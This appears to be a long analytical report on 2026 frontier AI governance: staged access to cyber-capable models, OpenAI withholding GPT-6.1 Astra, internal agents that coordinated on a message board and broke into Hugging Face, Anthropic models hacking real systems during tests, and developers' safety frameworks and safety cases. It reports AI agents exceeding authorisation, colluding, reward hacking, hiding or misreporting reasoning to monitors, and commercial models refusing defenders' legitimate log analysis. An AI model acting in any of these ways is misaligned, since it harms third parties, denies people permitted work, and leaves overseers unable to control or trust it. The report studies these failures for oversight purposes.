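| Date in 2026 | Change in access to models of this class |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for about 50 organisations |
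| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join |
| 9 June | Fable 5 opens to the public, and Glasswing partners can move to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| About 1 September | Vetted individuals can apply for Mythos 5.1 |
| 6 October | A programme with three levels of access replaces Glasswing membership |

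The public waited 63 days after the announcement for a model of this class, and longer for one without the extra restrictions on security work.

### Who gets the less restricted model

Anthropic gradually replaced invitations with applications. Its Cyber Verification Program already let security professionals use its weaker models with fewer safeguards. In August, Anthropic extended the program as part of a wider effort to share Mythos 5. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it also promised $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, with patching as a main purpose. Since 6 October, applicants have chosen between three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models.

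OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which it vets researchers and organisations before giving them models that can speed up their defensive work. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and applying to Anthropic's. By the summer, the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

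These programmes give Anthropic and OpenAI a great deal of influence over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access from the start, while many of their competitors did not.

The best reply is that the benefits reach people who never use the model. Everyone who installs Firefox 150 gets the 271 fixes. Giving access to the maintainers of widely used software is therefore a sensible way to protect many people with few accounts. It does less for a hospital or a town council that runs its own old software, which no partner will scan. Such an organisation can use Fable 5, but the classifiers may send its security questions to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management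 for research, acknowledged to Axios that this would happen to some legitimate work.

Independent researchers had to wait longest for access. Anthropic chose outside organisations, such as METR and Epoch AI, to test Mythos Preview before the announcement, but a security researcher working alone could not check the company's claims directly until the scheme opened to individuals almost five months later. Even then, researchers learned little about the model itself. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, design, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

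Wider access also gives intruders more accounts to steal. Anthropic monitored its partners' use of Mythos Preview for signs of hacking but did not block suspicious requests, since defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. Anyone who took over a partner's account could therefore have used the model for attacks until Anthropic noticed. Anthropic made the organisations that joined in June meet security requirements first, which reduces this risk, but it still depends on how well roughly 200 security teams protect their accounts.

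### What defenders did with the time

Large software makers used the two months well, improving the security of widely used products. Mozilla made 423 fixes in April. According to Anthropic's May update, a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Some of these improvements would have happened anyway, because Mozilla and others were already finding flaws with public models.

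Open-source projects benefited much less from the period. When Anthropic last counted before the release of Fable 5, 455 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to them had no known patch. Fable 5's classifiers therefore had to keep the public from using a model of this class to exploit those flaws.

The delay also gave Anthropic time to build the classifiers. That may have been its most valuable result, because the classifiers continue to limit misuse after the head start ends. Nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented. Doing so would be hard, because it would require knowing how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026.

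Defenders had somewhat longer before anyone could download a comparable model. Kimi K3's weights came out 111 days after the Glasswing announcement. K3 was still weaker at cyberattacks, completing AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos Preview.

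## GPT-6.1 Astra and the models kept inside (2026)

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. OpenAI withheld the model because of how it behaved when people gave it tasks, whereas Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it.

### A fault in the model's conduct

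OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Mint reports that in tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe (*OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Rai (2026) adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

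The model's abilities were not the obstacle to releasing it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra even though it rated that model's hacking ability as "Critical" under its frontier safety framework. It relied on safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as high-risk.

Those safeguards do little about a fault in conduct. Vetting customers and blocking suspicious requests can reduce misuse, but a model that exceeds its permissions does so for honest customers too, and their requests look harmless. Early access for defenders wouldn't help either, because they have nothing to patch. The developer has to retrain the model or limit what it can access. But a fault in conduct can be easier to fix than a dangerous capability, because a model that learns to respect its permissions is still useful, while one that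 can no longer find software flaws is of little use to the people who fix them.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If an agent can't open a file it needs, a lazy one reports that the job is impossible, while an overly persistent one might use a colleague's password it found elsewhere. Training that rewards only finished tasks favours using the password.

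An agent can reduce this trade-off by stopping to ask. OpenAI was already expanding its use of automated graders that reward models for asking for clarification, or for stopping safely when a task is broken. But asking makes an agent less useful, because people use agents partly to avoid supervising every step.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed after cutting off their internet access. It had also expanded its monitoring for model misbehaviour, strengthened containment during training and testing, and limited the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

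There is less evidence that the model's own conduct improved. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as people intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

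These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how far OpenAI fixed the withheld version's faults. Jain had called the company's standard "extremely high", but outsiders cannot tell from that description what a model must do to pass.

Outside tests matter because they can contradict the developer's own. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

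### How models under test broke into Hugging Face

Withholding a model from the public does not contain it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

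OpenAI was running many copies of these models as separate agents. It meant to keep most of them off the internet and out of contact with one another. The table combines OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents find ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month |
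| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI's security team rebuilds it without grasping what the agents had been doing, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents obtain access to Hugging Face's systems and spread through them |
| 13 to 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
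| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which AI model was behind it |
| 19 and 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to connect its models with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The intruders accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

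The agents were trying to pass a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. During the breach, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

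OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Others found the board and refused to take part. One agent stopped because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Testing agents one at a time would miss this kind of influence.

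The models inside OpenAI had weaker safeguards than the ones it sold. The company had turned off the filters that block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It had also left out ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. In later tests, restoring these cut the models' tendency to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests either. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from its investigation.

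OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused some model development for two weeks. On 20 September, a different agent got around a restriction meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false. Either OpenAI ranked this alert lower, or its staff were slow to act. Anthropic's models also entered outside systems during security tests.

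### Commercial models refused to help the defenders

Hugging Face first tried using commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The security team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

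The episode is good evidence that open models can help defenders, even if they are not the most capable models. It is weaker evidence that every defender can follow the advice, since Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice. A small hospital would more likely depend on a hosted model whose provider had already approved the hospital for security work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme only after the attack.

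### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarises their claim that the models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests.

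The employees named two technical problems. One is that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. The other is that developers rely on models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

Some thought the companies could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The debate included whether to keep future models for internal use only. Business Today reports that another option under consideration is to offer the models' abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would limit what customers could ask for, but the full model would still run inside the company.

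OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security.

Anonymous accounts like these are hard to check, and they do not show how many employees hold each view. The technical claims are more credible than the rest because OpenAI has published similar findings. When it investigated the July breach, it found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training. Its system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Neither finding shows that control is impossible. Outsiders have less evidence to judge some employees' fear that executives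 would put profits ahead of safety.

### Common limits, a slower pace and the case against

Leaders of both companies had already called for restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a sceptical article, quotes two of their essays. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly, though without halting training or technical progress. He also wanted outside evaluation of models, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed.

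OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" for the industry on 22 November, in an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Developers would exceed the limits only once they understood their models' behavior well enough. He also published figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

Both proposals would apply before a developer had anything to release, so they address dangers that remain when a model is withheld. Amodei's slower pace would give safety researchers more time but would not by itself specify what they must achieve. Pachocki's limits would make progress depend on how well a company understands its models, but somebody would have to decide when it understood them well enough, and the company has an interest in saying that it does. Either plan would also need cooperation between competitors,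 which antitrust law may restrict.

Critics think the danger is overstated. CBS News quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". The investor David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, accepted that some caution was warranted but said the warnings were "becoming a panic" and that AI companies should manage the risks themselves. President Trump called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it could let China overtake the United States.

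The critics are right that a break-in at one company is far less serious than human extinction, and the breach is weak evidence for the most extreme forecasts. But the case for better containment does not depend on those forecasts, because Hugging Face confirmed the damage from its own records. The events of 2026 give mixed support to Sacks's view that companies can manage the risks. OpenAI voluntarily withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not prevent the attack in July even though its staff had seen agents reaching the internet in May. The argument about China is much stronger against a long pause in training than against monitoring the models a company already has.

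### What a norm for internal use would need

Release norms apply when a developer is about to give outsiders access to a model. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind the July breach, so it could have followed even a strict release norm without preventing the attack.

A norm for internal deployment would have to require developers to have containment and monitoring in place before they begin training or testing a model that might be able to escape. A review before staff use a model, like Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, is useful but would have come too late at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, and they attacked Hugging Face during a test of their abilities.

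Tests of hacking ability cannot simply use the public product's safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to. OpenAI's August rules therefore require monitors instead of refusals. Monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. For Astra-class models, they must do so whenever the model uses tools for any purpose. This is a reasonable response to the July breach, but monitoring will protect less if models learn to hide their reasoning, so the rules should not rely on it alone.

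Release norms mostly limit which people may use a model. Inside a company, access limits must also cover what the model can reach, including the internet, stored passwords and other agents, which matters just as much. OpenAI has begun isolating risky work so that one failure does not expose the rest of its network. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In July, testing resumed after a repair that fixed the broken service but did not address the agents' behaviour.

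Outsiders also need to know about models that they cannot buy or test. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises METR's pilot review of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without the company's permission. It published this conclusion on 19 May, a week after an agent at OpenAI left its first message for others. The review shows that outside assessment of internal models is practical when companies agree to it, but a voluntary review leaves out companies that do not agree.

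METR wants independent investigators to establish the root cause of accidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR investigated the July breach at OpenAI's invitation, which limited what it could examine and report. OpenAI chose the period and the topics, and it could remove information that was not already public. METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's network, so it could not explain why the warning signs in May had not led to action.

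METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it made some writing and editing decisions partly out of concern that the report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand complete records of agents' work. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

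Prompt notice also matters to victims. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible for the attack. If OpenAI had been required to tell an outside authority when agents first reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the attack, somebody might have asked then how it was containing them.

The notice does not have to be public. Details of how agents escaped could help attackers. A confidential report to a government body would avoid much of that risk, but the body would need staff who could understand the report and the power to make the company stop.

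## What a competent developer should be able to show

An authority that received confidential reports of AI accidents would need a standard for judging the companies that sent them. The most detailed early proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. His *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) describes the kind of organisation that could safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He wrote it in 2017, and MIRI published it almost unedited in May 2022 after repeatedly failing to produce a revision it liked.

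In 2012, a LessWrong commenter asked why humanity can't meet a Gödel machine's minimal standard. The commenter only wanted people to keep a dangerous recipe secret, but Yudkowsky asks for much more.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

The table pairs each requirement with a weaker effort that people might mistake for it.

| Dimension | What the project needs | A token effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Trustworthy people control the code and any running AGI, both legally and in practice | A well-meaning director whom investors could replace |
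| Research closure | Everyone agrees that some results must stay secret, and staff learn only what they need to know | Staff may decline to publish, at some cost to their careers |
| Operational security | Protection at the level of a military or intelligence agency | Strangers can't wander through the building |
| Common good | Leaders and staff credibly aim to benefit everyone, now and in the long term | Public statements about benefiting humanity |
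| Alignment mindset | Someone able to invent new safety methods has technical control, and all staff expect the work to be very hard | A safety team that managers can ignore |
| Resources | Enough talent, computing power and unpublished insight for a lead of about two years | Enough money to attract good researchers |

Several of these requirements follow from Yudkowsky's prediction that a careful project would spend at least a year with code that could already cause a catastrophe but that nobody yet knew how to use safely. Anyone who stole the code during that time could skip the safety work and run it at full power. The project therefore needs secrecy to protect the code, and a long lead over competitors so that it has time for the safety work.

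A related MIRI summary from 2017 adds that developers should be able to explain what problem each part of the system is solving, and should make only changes that preserve this ability. Nobody can give such an explanation for every part of a large language model.

### Objections to the six dimensions

MIRI wrote in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all the conditions, and no project clearly meets them all now. A standard that everyone fails gives a developer little help in choosing between two imperfect plans. Yudkowsky could reply that the standard has to match the difficulty of the problem, whether or not anyone can meet it. That is fair when deciding whether anyone should build AGI, but a regulator or a customer also needs to know which company is doing better.

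The two-year lead is especially hard to achieve. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Trying to get that far ahead could also speed up the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a company at the front has more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the field.

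Some of the requirements conflict. Only a state can easily provide military-grade security, but a project that relied on a state might lose control of its own system, a problem Yudkowsky recognised. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the project's leaders are trustworthy or committed to the common good.

A partial solution is to let a few outsiders see the secrets and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with its staff over about 11 weeks in 2026, then redacted much of METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid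 Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than trusting the company alone.

The six dimensions also have little to do with releasing a product. MIRI imagined a project to build a system with only the abilities needed for a specific task, whereas AI companies sell general-purpose models to millions of people. Rules about customers and misuse are instead found in the companies' own policies.

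### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- It could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- A company relies heavily on models that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe more likely.
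- Models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research.

For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect weights from attackers who want help with new weapons, at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but does not promise to meet that level if its rivals don't. The fourth level is meant to stop most attacks by capable states.

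This is a large change from the original 2023 policy, in which Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level.

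The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Tests against the thresholds, and safeguards for models at High or Critical | Tests, and a safety case for models at a critical level |
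| Security of weights | At least its present protections, with stronger ones recommended for the industry | Controls that increase with capability | A recommended security level for each critical capability |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee | Internal review councils |
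| If rivals are less careful | No promise to follow the industry recommendations alone | May relax its safeguards under certain conditions | May make its own adoption depend on what others adopt |

All three companies make the final decision themselves, but Anthropic has one useful extra check. If it wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve.

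*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific dangers that OpenAI has named and can measure. This second criticism looks stronger after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promises a revision.

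Anthropic's policy still has the gap that came up with Claude Mythos Preview, since none of its four thresholds is about hacking.

### What happens when a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

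The clause follows from the marginal-risk argument, but it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. OpenAI did not need the clause to release GPT-6 Astra, because it argued that its safeguards were sufficient.

Under Anthropic's policy, if the company has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

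These commitments leave out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor careful competitors to match, so nothing in the three scenarios obliges it to wait. It says it may still pause, and in November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic therefore did more than its policy clearly required, but it could choose not to next time.

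### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can find the weakest claim.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model as a hosted service, and its tests show that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous toxin. Its main claim is that the service will lead to very few cases of serious help. It supports this with three smaller claims:

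1. Filters block 99 per cent of serious attempts to get such help. The evidence is a trial in which skilled testers tried to get past them.
2. Monitoring catches 80 per cent of the remaining attempts before the user gets enough help to succeed. The evidence is a set of staged attempts that the monitoring staff did not know about.
3. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filters. The evidence is a series of attempted break-ins by an outside security firm.

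If 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt, the expected number who get through is

$$1{,}000 \times (1-0.99) \times (1-0.80) = 2$$

A reviewer can now ask precise questions, such as whether a trick that fools the filters also fools the monitoring. If it always does, ten people get through instead of two. The reviewer can also ask whether somebody could steal the weights, in which case the first two claims give no protection. The case does not establish whether two is an acceptable number, so somebody must set that limit, preferably before seeing the result.

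A safety case is simpler for a weak model, because the developer only has to show that the model can't cause the harm. As models improve, the developer has to rely more on safeguards and on the model's own conduct, which are harder to test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this method to the danger that a model might pursue goals of its own. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about. It then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

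The report also includes Claude's review of the argument. This may catch mistakes, but it is poor evidence that Claude is safe, because a model with hidden goals would have a reason to approve it.

### A threshold that was hard to define

It can be difficult to say in advance what a test should measure. Anthropic, for example, considers its research threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

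In the policy's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain each year. Doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of it into one, an 81-fold gain ($9 \times 9 = 81$). Making researchers twice as productive might fall far short of this, because experiments also need computing power and time.

Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. A reasonable argument for this is that the company wants to detect runaway acceleration. But a company invites suspicion when it redefines a limit it is approaching, whatever its reasons.

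METR then reviewed Anthropic's August assessment using non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate report, METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than research judgement.

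METR published both reports on 5 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what Anthropic said next. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote in a filing for its sale of shares that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research.

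Acting on a forecast is sensible, since waiting for a model that clearly crosses the threshold could leave too little time to prepare. Under the policy, Anthropic must now get an outside review whenever a risk report covers models past the threshold and leaves out important information. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require the company to stop.

### Grades, late documents and ordinary mistakes

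The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December Anthropic stayed at a C+, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, and no other company got more than a D. In both editions, the Institute gave no company more than a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme risks. SaferAI, another non-profit, scored companies' risk management in 2025 and gave none more than 35 per cent.

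The two organisations agreed on the top two companies but not on the order below them, with SaferAI placing Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. The grades depend on which practices the graders count and how they weight them, and they also reward companies that publish more. METR's 2026 review is more useful than a letter grade because it identifies a particular judgement the company may have got wrong.

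Companies have also released models without the documents that outsiders need. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. A late document may describe good tests, but outsiders cannot check them before people start using the model.

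Anthropic (2026) reported smaller lapses in a review of its policy's first year. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform as well as it can, such as taking the best of several attempts. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic responded to the delay by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

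*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the people who are supposed to apply a framework still have the staff and authority to do so.

Some of the most revealing failures were routine mistakes that had little to do with thresholds. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Days later, the company accidentally included the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a public software package. Neither leak included model weights, but careful checking should have caught both mistakes.

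Anthropic made a more dangerous mistake when it tested its models' hacking ability. It told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. According to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. It had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

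Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributes the incidents to the models' behaviour as well as the configuration. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. A model with better judgement would have stopped, but Anthropic should not have had to rely on that. Someone could have found the configuration fault beforehand by checking whether the test machine could reach an outside website.

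These incidents support Yudkowsky's emphasis on the whole organisation. Anthropic received the best grades of any company and wrote one of the most detailed policies, yet it failed at a basic precaution. Its later actions suggest that it took the problem seriously, but they also show how much there was to fix. By November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

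### Six minimum abilities

Yudkowsky wrote about an ideal AGI project, the companies wrote about their own products, and academics have written general guidance for developers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists minimum expectations that include identifying foreseeable misuse, testing models as an attacker would, and deciding explicitly at each major stage whether to proceed. These sources and the failures of 2026 support a short list of abilities that a developer should have before releasing a dangerous model.

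| Ability | Evidence a developer could show | Can outsiders check it? | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee misuse | A list of likely misuses, written before training and later compared with what users did | Partly, if the developer publishes the list | How well anyone can predict the uses of a general-purpose model |
| Measure capability | Tests in which skilled people try to get the most out of the model | Yes for released models, but only by invitation for internal ones | Whether models behave normally when they recognise a test |
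| Secure the weights | The results of attempted break-ins by independent experts | Only by invitation, and a theft may go unnoticed | Whether any company can keep out the most capable states |
| Contain tests | Proof that someone tested the isolation before the model ran | Rarely, unless a failure harms somebody outside | How much delay to research is acceptable |
| Detect and reverse harm | The time from first alert to shutdown, in drills and real incidents | Partly, because customers notice when a service stops | Whether developers of open-weight models can meet this requirement |
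| Decide not to release | A named person or body with the power to refuse, and past cases of refusal or delay | Partly, because outsiders see announced decisions but not the full reasons | Whether a rival's release is a good reason to go ahead |

The list leaves out Yudkowsky's two-year lead, which only one developer could have at a time, and his demand for closed research, which other sources reject or limit. It also leaves out commitment to the common good, which matters a great deal but has no agreed test. A developer with selfish aims could have all six abilities.

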